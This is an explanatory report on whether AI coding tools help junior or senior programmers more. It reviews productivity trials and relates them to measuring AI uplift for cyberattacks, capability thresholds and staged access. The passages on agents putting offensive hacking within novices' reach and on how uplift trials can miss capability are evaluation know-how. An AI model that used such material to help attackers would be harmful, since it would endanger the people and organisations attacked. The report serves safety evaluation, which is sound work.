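# Whether AI code generation helps novices or experts more, and what that means for cyber misuse thresholds

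## What does it mean to say AI helps novices more than experts?

AI coding systems write computer programs from instructions in ordinary language, and the newer ones also run those programs and fix what fails. Both professional programmers and people who have never written code use them. Which group gains more matters to employers and teachers. It also matters for computer security, because a system that can write ordinary software can write software for breaking into computers. Trials have produced conflicting results, both among working programmers and among people attempting simulated cyberattacks. Some of the conflict is about facts, and some arises because studies define "more" and "novice" differently.

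People who evaluate AI models for safety care whether a tool helps novices or experts more because the harms differ. A tool that mostly helps novices increases the number of attackers, while one that mostly helps experts makes the worst attacks worse. *Hacking with AI* (2024), a report from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, links the first harm to ransomware and other crime for money, and the second to espionage and conflict between states. DFRLab was pessimistic about the effect of adding more attackers. Many organisations already suffer break-ins every year through deceived employees or vulnerable software, and there is little sign that attackers have run out of weaknesses to exploit. If that is right, attacks are limited more by the number of attackers than by the number of targets, and even unskilled newcomers would find something to break into.

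### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much access to an AI system improves a person's performance, compared with having the same resources without it. The comparison is needed because someone who finishes a task with a chatbot might also have finished it with a search engine. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the basic test with an example from biology. Novices work through a simulated sequence of steps with and without the model, and the evaluator measures how much access raises their success rate. If the evaluator randomly assigns people to the two conditions, the test is a randomised controlled trial. Random assignment stops the keener or abler people from all choosing the AI, so any difference beyond luck comes from the AI.

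*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) says the comparison group, which works without the model, should have whatever a determined person could already use, such as search engines, public documents and ordinary software. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its comparison group had internet access through a traditional search engine, and the paper counts uplift as "material" only if the effect is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

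A badly chosen baseline can create apparent uplift or hide real uplift. If the comparison group has no internet at all, the measured uplift includes everything a web search would have found. If people in that group use a chatbot without permission, measured uplift shrinks towards zero even though the AI is helping everybody. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this second problem among the standard threats to such trials. It also notes that many developers' thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities without specifying whether those humans already have AI. That omission will matter more as older models become standard tools for everyone, because uplift over web search differs from uplift over last year's chatbot.

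Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next, which involves no human user. "AI helps novices more than experts" lacks almost all the details in the paper's template for a proper claim, which covers the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the period of study.

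### Points, ratios and people over the bar

Take an invented case. AI lifts novices from 10% to 20% success at some hacking task, and lifts experts from 60% to 75%. By ratio the novices gained more: their success rate doubled, while the experts' rose by a factor of 1.25. By percentage points the experts gained more, 15 against 10. (Odds, a measure common in medical statistics, put the groups almost level: the novices' odds of success rose 2.25-fold and the experts' twofold.)

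A third measure is the number of people who cross a fixed bar with AI's help. Suppose an attack is worth attempting only for someone with at least a 15% chance of success, and everyone in a group has the group's average chance. Then AI moves all the novices over the bar but none of the experts, because they were already above it. If the bar is 70%, only the experts cross it, and if it is 50%, nobody does. In real groups, people's chances vary more, so the count depends on how many people are just below the bar.

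The answer also depends on how many novices and experts there are. Suppose success means completing one attack, and 100,000 novices and 1,000 experts each try once. If AI raises the novices' success rate by 10 percentage points and the experts' by 15, it adds 10,000 successful novices but only 150 successful experts. This count treats every success as equally harmful, though an expert may pick a much more damaging target. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) leaves open how to weigh many slightly better novices against one actor who becomes able to mount a very large attack.

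Researchers use the term "skill-levelling" when AI narrows the gap between less and more skilled users. Whether the gap narrows also depends on how it is measured. In the invented case, the gap widens from 50 to 55 points, but it narrows when measured as a ratio, because the experts go from being six times as likely to succeed as the novices to 3.75 times as likely.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio *U* = HAI / H, which is the performance of human and AI together divided by that of the human alone. It has no units, so evaluators can compare a task scored in minutes with one scored in marks. But it hides the starting point, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give a ratio of five. It also allows higher ratios for people who start low. Experts who begin at 60% cannot exceed a ratio of 1.67, because success stops at 100%, whereas novices who begin at 10% can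 reach a ratio of ten.

The ratio becomes infinite when the baseline is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a "novel-capability flag", meaning that the AI has enabled someone to do a task they could not do at all before, and that the case deserves the closest scrutiny. This is sensible if the baseline is truly zero, but small trials can't establish that. If unaided novices succeed 5% of the time, there is more than a one-in-three chance that nobody in a group of 20 will succeed. The flag also treats a rise to 1% the same as a rise to 90%.

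Official forecasts have the same ambiguity. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a January 2024 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), graded the expected uplift for three tiers of attacker. For phishing and similar deception, the least skilled tier received the top grade, "significant uplift (from low base)", and the two tiers above it received "uplift". These labels don't show which tier would gain more in absolute terms. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests AI agents on real jobs with and without human feedback, avoids this problem by reporting both the absolute and the relative lift in success rate.

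### Speed and quality

AI gives no uplift in success to an expert who would have succeeded anyway, but if it halves the time the work takes, that expert can attack twice as many targets. Speed therefore needs to be measured separately from completion. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a RAND trial, estimates the two separately. Average finishing times can mislead because they include only people who finish. If AI helps some weak novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their slow times can make the AI group's average worse even though every individual got faster.

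Quality is harder to score. Gupta and colleagues had specialists grade written attack plans stage by stage for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which plans had AI help. These grades capture differences that a pass or fail would miss. However, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI may raise scores by making answers more fluent or longer without improving the person's ability. Code can also seem better than it is, since a program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing, and beginners lack the skill to notice.

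### Who counts as a novice?

The least skilled person is the complete beginner, who has no working experience of the task and perhaps none of programming. Students and hobbyists come next. Junior professionals are considerably more skilled. A junior programmer writes code for a living and is a novice only in comparison with senior colleagues. An expert can do the task unaided at a professional level. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses a similar scale to grade tasks by the experience a human would need for them. Apprentice-level tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert-level tasks typically require more than ten.

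Studies and policies set very different skill levels for their less skilled group. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) is the smallest of these studies, with a single researcher attempting hacking exercises.

| Source | Who stands at the lower end |
|---|---|
| DFRLab | Four volunteers: three with no coding experience, one with three years of it |
| *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* | One researcher with no experience of hacking or of penetration testing (authorised hacking that looks for weaknesses) |
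| Gupta and colleagues | People with at least one college-level course in the relevant science and no finished degree in it; no minimum for nuclear weapons |
| NCSC | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals and politically motivated hackers |
| Frontier Model Forum, describing Amazon's cyber threshold | A "moderately skilled actor", for instance someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations |

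A researcher who has never hacked anything probably knows how to read documentation and how to keep going when a program fails. An opportunistic criminal may lack both skills but has a motive that study volunteers don't, so results from one group are weak evidence about the other.

Even within one study, the labels "novice" and "expert" are only as reliable as the screening used to assign them. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* notes that self-reported skill can be unreliable and that rigorous testing takes a lot of resources. The project it describes screened 269 candidates to find 61 who qualified. Familiarity with AI is also separate from security skill. Someone with no security training who works with AI every day may get more out of a model than a security veteran who has barely used one, and researchers who record only security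 skill will attribute the difference to the wrong cause.

### Chatbots, agents and the tests

The kind of AI system determines how much skill the user still needs. A chatbot answers questions and writes code, but the user must run the code, read the errors and judge whether an answer is wrong. An agent plans, runs commands and corrects itself over many steps with little human input. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this difference. After an earlier trial in which people worked with chatbots, the researchers gave the same challenges to an agent, and the human only had to write simple prompts and attend to stalled processes.

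When a person uses an agent, "uplift" can be an odd word for what happens, because the person may contribute little beyond the request. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want every trial to include a third condition, in which the AI works alone. If the AI alone does as well as the human and AI together, the human is passing on the AI's work.

Most of the tests use one of two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), the player exploits a weakness in a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof of success. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such challenges and rates their difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve them in competition, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for attacks that take many steps. The ranges in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*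 imitate small company networks, and one requires 32 steps. These ranges have no defenders and the attacker starts with a foothold inside, so completing one is easier than attacking a company that monitors its network.

An attack chain is the sequence of stages an attacker must complete to reach a goal. DFRLab groups them into studying the target, getting in, gaining wider privileges and moving through the network, doing the damage, and avoiding detection. Chains complicate every measure of uplift. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of five independent stages, and so completes about 3% of attacks. If AI makes one stage certain, the figure rises to about 6%. The success rate doubles for both the stage and the whole attack, but it rises by 50 percentage points for the stage and about 3 for the attack. If any other stage is impossible, the success rate for the whole attack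 does not rise at all.

### Thresholds and staged access

AI developers use these measurements to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A misuse threshold is a capability threshold based on what malicious users could do with the model. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members commonly use two cyber thresholds. A model reaches one if it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out an attack from start to finish on its own. The members' frameworks generally set no threshold for help to highly skilled, well-funded groups, although the Forum grants that these groups may be able to do the greatest harm.

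One response when a model reaches a threshold is staged access, in which the developer releases the capability to vetted users first, and to others later or with more safeguards. This is meant to give defenders time to repair their systems. AISI calls this time an "adaptation buffer", the interval between when defenders learn of a capability and when attackers can make practical use of it. Staged access requires the developer to keep control of the model, so it isn't possible once an open-weight model is released, because anyone can download the parameters and run the model without the developer's controls.

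## Do junior or senior programmers gain more from AI coding tools?

Experiments inside companies suggest that junior programmers gain more from AI coding tools, while the largest study of public code found gains only for senior ones. The evidence on both sides is weak because comparing the gains of two groups takes far more data than measuring the average gain, and most of these studies were barely large enough to measure the average.

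### The first Copilot trial

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial that drew wide attention to the subject. In May and June 2022, the researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. They randomly assigned 45 to use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. The other 50 worked without it but could still search the web. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, finds that every later extension to a broader population showed a smaller gain.

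Peng and colleagues also reported that less experienced programmers benefited more, but this result is much less certain. Participants had six years of experience on average, and the estimated time saving shrank by about eight minutes for each additional year. The p-value was 0.063, meaning that if experience made no difference, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The regression tested eight characteristics at once, so one such result by chance would not be surprising. Estimated savings were also larger for programmers aged 25 to 44 than for others, so those who gained most may have been adults who took up programming late.

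Copilot made little difference to whether people could complete the task. Thirty-five people finished in each group, and the small difference in success rates could easily have been due to chance. The trial measured how much Copilot sped up a task that most participants could already do.

### Three experiments at work

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed a much larger sample of 4,867 developers from randomised trials of Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The journal *Management Science* has since published the study. The companies ran the trials in 2022 and 2023 to decide whether or how widely to adopt the tool, and the researchers analysed the data afterwards.

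The main measure of output was the pull request, a finished piece of work that a developer submits for colleagues to review and add to the shared code. Developers who used Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the plausible range is about 6% to 46%. At Microsoft, where developers in the comparison group averaged 0.86 pull requests a week before the trial, the estimated gain of 27% is about one extra pull request every four weeks.

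The estimated gains were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial after large layoffs. The incomplete data from that trial gave an estimate of minus 39%, with an error almost as large. Including those data lowers the combined gain to 21%.

At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and the figure reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails months later. Because many developers didn't use the tool they were offered, Cui and colleagues estimate two effects. The effect of access is the difference between everyone who was offered Copilot and everyone who wasn't, regardless of who used it. For the effect of use, they attribute that whole difference to the people who adopted the tool. If half of a group adopts Copilot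 and the group's output rises by 10%, the users' output must have risen by 20%, assuming the offer had no effect on the other half.

A group can gain more from access simply because more of its members use the tool. Junior developers did use it more. By the end of the period studied, 81.6% of Microsoft's more recent hires had tried Copilot, compared with 72.1% of longer-serving staff, and the recent hires were more likely to keep using it. The difference by job level was smaller, with 79.2% of juniors and 74.4% of seniors having tried it.

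Only Microsoft supplied hire dates and job levels, so the comparisons by experience use about 1,500 developers rather than all 4,867. The table shows the change in weekly pull requests for each half of the Microsoft sample, with the p-value for the difference between the halves.

| Groups compared at Microsoft | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Recent hires / longer-serving staff | +15% / −5% (p below 0.01) | +39% / +13% (p = 0.21) |
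| Junior / senior job level | +13% / −8% (p below 0.01) | +40% / +7% (p = 0.13) |
| Fewer / more pull requests before the trial | +11% / −3% (p = 0.01) | +33% / +24% (p = 0.65) |

Among users, the less experienced half gained more whether experience was measured by past output, time at Microsoft or job level, but none of the differences is statistically reliable. The gap is smallest for past output, arguably the closest of the three to a measure of ability. Time at Microsoft is a poor measure of experience because a programmer who joins after twenty years elsewhere counts as a recent hire. Job level is also flawed because senior managers write less code.

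The effect of access shows a clear statistical gap between recent hires and longer-serving developers. This doesn't prove that recent hires benefit more from using the tool because, as Cui and colleagues caution, the effect of access mixes differences in uptake with differences in benefit per user. The sizes are also hard to believe. Over the first 29 weeks, access raised Microsoft developers' output by 3.9%, and the matching estimate for use was 22.2%. The ratio of the two implies that offering Copilot raised actual use by only about 18 percentage points on average over that period. If uptake among recent hires was near that average, those using Copilot would have had to produce about 85% more to raise the whole group's output by 15%. Longer-serving users would have had to lose more than a quarter of their output. Neither seems likely for an autocompletion tool.

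Part of the gap may exist because recent hires get faster as they learn a company's code, with or without AI. The main regression adjusts each week's output by the same amount for everyone. If the regressions by experience do the same, their estimates of Copilot's effect would include some of the recent hires' natural improvement, which would inflate the gap in both columns of the table.

Smaller studies at companies are inconclusive. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarises several. At ANZ Bank, about 100 participants worked on algorithmic problems in Python over six weeks. Those with Copilot finished 42.3% faster, and participants who were weakest in Python benefited most. A Google trial with 96 of its developers on a realistic C++ task found a 21% speed-up, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for proficiency and familiarity with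 the task. The senior developers were faster with AI than the junior ones. Borg and colleagues count this as contrary evidence, although seniors might well have been faster without AI too.

In a GitHub survey of 2,047 Copilot users, junior developers reported larger gains than senior ones. Self-reports like these deserve little weight. Participants in a study by Peng and colleagues guessed that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, but the measured time saving was 55.8%.

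### Practice with AI

Practice with the AI tool itself may matter more than seniority. Borg and colleagues' experiment, which ran in late 2024 and early 2025 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, offers some support for this. In the first phase, participants added a feature to an existing Java web application, producing 39 valid solutions with AI and 37 without. The median completion time was 30.7% shorter with AI. For participants who strongly agreed that they were habitual AI users, the estimated saving was 55.9% in the paper's abstract and about 60% in its results section. Being an advanced Java programmer rather than a beginner cut the time by an estimated 21%, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been a slowdown.

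The study's design can't show that habit matters more than seniority. In this phase, the researchers gave AI to volunteers who already used and liked it instead of randomising its use, and these volunteers may differ from the other participants in many ways. In the statistical model, the effect of AI can only grow with experience of using it, so the larger gains for habitual users are partly built in. Only 16 people in the AI group were habitual users. The Java result is about how fast skilled programmers are, not how much AI speeds them up. To compare habit with seniority, a trial would have to randomise access to AI among habitual and occasional users at each level of seniority.

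The timing data are also rough. About half the participants took breaks, and the researchers replaced many of the recorded times with participants' own estimates.

One participant's account is more informative than the averages. This developer had 30 years of experience but hadn't written Java for 15 years and had never used the framework in the task. They reported that the work would have taken much longer without AI, which supplied the framework knowledge they lacked. But they had to keep pushing the assistant towards current practice, and thought their experience was important for spotting poor code and dead ends. A single scale from junior to senior doesn't describe someone who is new to the framework but very experienced at programming.

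The second phase of the experiment tested whether code written faster with AI was harder for other developers to extend. Borg and colleagues randomly assigned a new group of 75 developers to extend either the AI-assisted code or the unassisted code, this time without AI. They found no significant difference in how long the work took, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

### The evidence from GitHub

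The strongest evidence for the opposite view comes from *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). They studied more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers on GitHub, the website where programmers share code. They estimate that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised developers' output by 3.6%. Experienced developers accounted for the gain, while early-career developers showed no significant benefit.

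Developers don't generally label AI-written code, so Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to detect it for their 2025 preprint. They collected functions that people wrote in 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. One AI model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The classifier was trained to tell the human and AI versions apart. The researchers then tested whether each developer's output was higher in quarters when more of that person's code came from AI. Comparing developers with themselves removes the effect of fixed differences in talent, and a further adjustment removes the effect of changes that affected everyone in the same quarter.

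The preprint did not break down gains by experience. It found that newcomers to GitHub used AI more than veterans, and its reasoning was that this would, other things equal, narrow the productivity gap between junior and senior workers. The published study found instead that less experienced programmers gained less from AI than experienced ones, although they used it more. In the final figures, reported in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, AI wrote 37% of the code of less experienced programmers and 27% of the code of experienced ones.

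The preprint acknowledges that this design is weaker than a randomised trial at showing cause and effect. A developer who starts an ambitious project may write more code and use more AI because of it, and the analysis would count the extra code as a benefit of AI. The preprint also reports a check on data from before AI coding tools existed, when any "AI code" the classifier found had to be a false alarm. These false alarms didn't predict output, so the result probably doesn't come from the classifier mistaking productive developers' coding style for AI code. But the check can't rule out that ambitious projects increase both AI use and output.

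Some reasons for doubt apply specifically to the finding about juniors. The preprint measures experience as years of activity on GitHub, so a veteran who had always worked on private company code would be counted as a beginner after joining. Newcomers also have short records, which leaves fewer quarters to compare and makes a real benefit harder to detect. Finding no significant benefit doesn't show that the benefit is zero, and Daniotti's statement, quoted by Utrecht University, that "Beginners hardly benefit at all" goes further than the abstract does.

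The two large studies might both be right, because they covered different tools and measured output differently. Cui and colleagues studied an autocompletion tool from 2022 and 2023. Daniotti and colleagues covered whatever AI people were using up to the end of 2024, including chatbots that write whole functions on request, and a whole function takes more judgment to evaluate than a suggested next line. Cui and colleagues mainly counted finished pull requests, while Daniotti and colleagues counted commits, which are saved batches of changes. When output is measured in commits, the Microsoft gap by job level almost disappears, at 21% for juniors and 16% for seniors, though the gap by time at the company remains at 27% against 8%.

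Supervision could also explain some of the difference. At Microsoft, code must pass automated checks and a colleague's review before it is added to the main product. If a junior developer submits a flawed AI draft, a reviewer can catch the flaw and send it back. The finished work still counts as the junior's output, and the junior's figures don't include the reviewer's time. Somebody working alone on a public project may have no such help. Neither study tested this explanation.

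The company trials deserve more weight on whether AI causes a gain for employed programmers, because they randomised access to the tools. They make it likely that juniors gain, but they don't establish that juniors gain more than seniors.

### Students and pooled results

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in productivity gains between studies of students, experienced programmers and mixed groups (p = 0.138). It combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity from 2022 to 2025, in which AI raised productivity by an average of 0.33 standard deviations, a moderate effect. With so few studies, the test could easily have missed a real difference between the groups.

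The setting mattered much more. The average effect was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Comparing beginners in one study with professionals in another can therefore be misleading, because a laboratory study of students would probably show a larger gain than a workplace study of professionals even if experience made no difference.

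Maier and colleagues also pooled ten studies of people learning to program, with 1,069 participants ranging from middle school to university. These students are much closer to true beginners than the programmers at Microsoft. The studies compared exam results after instruction with or without AI. The average effect was 0.14 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47, so AI may have helped learning, harmed it slightly or had no effect. The results also varied significantly with whether the exam allowed AI, as it did in three of the ten studies.

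Beginners' performance with AI is different from what they learn from it. A student can use AI to hand in working programs all term without learning to write one. For misuse, performance with the tool usually matters more, because an attacker can keep using it. Learning becomes important if the developer bans the attacker's account, because the attacker then keeps only the skill they have picked up and the code they have saved.

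### From programmers to attackers

Most of the "less experienced" people in these productivity studies are not novices in the sense that matters for cyber misuse. Peng and colleagues advertised for "experienced JavaScript engineers", and the juniors in the Microsoft trial had passed the company's hiring process. Even if juniors gain more than seniors, it doesn't follow that people who can't program gain more still. A tool that only suggests code may be of little use below some level of knowledge, so the benefit could rise from senior to junior programmers and then drop sharply for complete beginners.

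The measured outcomes are also more relevant to skilled attackers than to novices. Most of these studies recorded speed or output, and the participants could mostly do the work unaided, much like a competent attacker who wants to work faster. A threshold for novice misuse depends on whether AI lets someone complete an attack they couldn't complete before. Only one trial here reported success rates, and it found no significant change.

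The working conditions were also easier than an attacker's. Peng and colleagues' participants had a written specification and twelve automatic tests that they could run as often as they liked. A company developer can ask colleagues for help. Someone attacking a real system has to work out alone why an attempt failed, and each failed attempt may alert the defenders.

The finding about uptake may carry over better. Less experienced people used AI more both at Microsoft and on GitHub, the one point on which the two large studies agree. A laboratory trial that gives every participant a model and tells them to use it measures only the benefit of use. But the number of additional attackers also depends on how many people adopt the tool, and unskilled people may adopt it more readily.

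## Why does the answer change with the difficulty of the task and the kind of tool?

An AI tool helps most when it can do something the user can't do, or can do only slowly. How often that happens depends on the user's skill, how hard the task is, and how much of the task the tool can handle. A trial of very experienced programmers using early-2025 tools on code they knew well came close to the extreme where the tool can add almost nothing.

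### Experts in their own code

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran the trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real work that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, AI couldn't raise measured productivity merely by producing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces, as it can in studies that count commits or pull requests.

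The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer than those on which they couldn't. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

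The slowdown is odd because developers who noticed that AI was wasting their time were free to go back to working by hand. Becker and colleagues think overconfidence explains part of it, since people who believe a tool is saving them a fifth of their time will keep using it. The developers accepted less than 44% of the code that Cursor generated, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing everything away and writing the solution by hand.

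Familiarity with the task also seems to have mattered. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best and on tasks they could do from memory. One developer, using a feature of the Git version-control system for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. Another said that an agent had no chance of beating the dedicated maintainer of a specialised piece of code. The trial was too small for these comparisons to be reliable, and it collected familiarity ratings only for the second half of the tasks. Still, this comparison has an advantage over those between junior and senior staff, because it compares largely the same people on familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

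The 19% figure is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects expert attackers. Someone breaking into a company's network usually hasn't spent five years working on it, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI greatly speeding up work on unfamiliar code.

### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out no effect. (The review *Vibe Coding* describes the returning group's estimate as essentially unchanged, but the sign had flipped: a 19% slowdown became an 18% speed-up.)

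METR doesn't trust these numbers, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One described avoiding anything that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. AI helps most on tasks like these, so leaving them out pushes the estimate towards zero. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. It was also unclear how much time to count towards each task, because some developers worked on other things while an agent ran.

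METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to fixed tasks that participants can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop people from withholding particular tasks. But that design would deter even more of the developers who depend on AI, and it would need more participants to detect the same effect.

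Trials of AI in hacking have the same problem. If the people who benefit most from AI refuse to join a trial where they might have to work without it, the trial will underestimate how much AI helps.

METR has since tried cheaper methods. In one study, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 sessions from January 2026 in which seven of its staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and METR divided that by the time the staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the staff. METR treats it as a soft upper bound on the speedup, partly because people use agents for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, which a trial of one task at a time can't capture.

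METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own employees gave lower estimates of value than any other subgroup, perhaps because they knew how far the developers in the first trial had misjudged themselves. Current agents probably speed up experienced developers, but the size of the speed-up is still unknown.

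### Autocomplete and two kinds of agent

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares three generations of tools using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The first is autocomplete, the kind of tool Cui and colleagues studied. The second is the interactive agent, which edits files and runs code while the developer watches and corrects it. The third is the autonomous agent, which works on a task alone and returns a finished pull request for the developer to review.

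The researchers matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, rather than randomising access. They used the earlier period because by 2025 many developers who appeared not to use AI may have been using it privately. The table covers output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For the first two tools, it shows the change in output relative to the matched developers. For autonomous agents, it shows only what the agents produced, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output.

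| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Software releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Interactive agents raised commits about three times as much as autocomplete did. The paper's headline figure, a 180% increase in commits, is the sum of the three columns. That figure warrants caution because the study didn't follow the same people through all three steps. The autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022, and the agent users adopted theirs in 2025.

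To check whether developers adopted AI tools and produced more because their projects were busy, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, had a lasting effect of about 23%. Busy projects could therefore explain some of the 109% increase for interactive agents, but probably not most of it.

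The gain also depended on the model inside the tool. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, it settled over the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the increase came more from better models than from practice. METR's first trial ended months before Opus 4.5 was released.

All three tools produced the largest percentage gains for the least active developers. With interactive agents, the least active quarter increased their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%. But the least active developers made only about 0.4 commits a week beforehand, compared with about 21 for the most active, so they gained roughly one commit a week while the most active gained roughly 13. Again, whether the tool narrowed the gap depends on whether one uses ratios or differences. Activity is also a poor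 measure of skill because, like years on GitHub, it leaves out work on private company code.

### From written code to finished software

The gains shrink at nearly every stage between writing code and releasing it. With interactive agents, developers changed more than eight times as many lines of code as before but released only 20% more software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch hadn't risen in any of the four.

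Their explanation is that each stage needs human work as well as the output of the stage before. Suppose the supply of code rises by a factor *A* while human effort at the next stage stays the same. In their model, the output of that next stage rises by a factor of

[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is how strongly the stage's output responds to its supply of code, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. The estimated σ is 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5 (an illustrative value), doubling the supply of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. An unlimited supply raises it by only 26%, because people still have to review the code and decide what to do with it.

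Some of those people are doing more work as a result. *Vibe Coding* cites a panel of 22,000 developers, tracked by the company Faros AI, in which individual gains persisted while review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) links coding agents to an 18% rise in warnings from automatic code checkers and a 35% rise in code complexity. Both increases lasted after the speed gains had faded.

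An attacker can skip some of these stages. Malicious software needs no approval from colleagues, and it doesn't have to be easy to maintain or popular with users. But an attack also has stages where writing code helps little, such as choosing a target and turning access into money. A large gain in writing attack code would probably still lead to a smaller gain in completed attacks, though there is no reason to expect the gain to shrink by the same proportion as in ordinary software.

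### Experience in directing agents

When an agent writes the code, the developer explains what to build and judges the result, and experience may help with both. According to Plushcap's summary of a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, companies using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests after it introduced its agent. Developers accepted 6% more of the agent's code for each additional standard deviation of experience.

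The newsletter article *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that, for each standard deviation of experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to plan with the agent before asking it to write anything. Developers who planned first accepted more of what the agent produced. Sarkar, quoted by LeadDev, describes a shift from typing code to "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents".

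These differences are small, and acceptance rate is an imperfect measure of success. Experienced developers may accept more because they give clearer instructions, because they know which tasks not to give the agent, or because they check its work less. But data on professional practice in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) suggest that working with AI is a trainable skill that doesn't reliably come with seniority.

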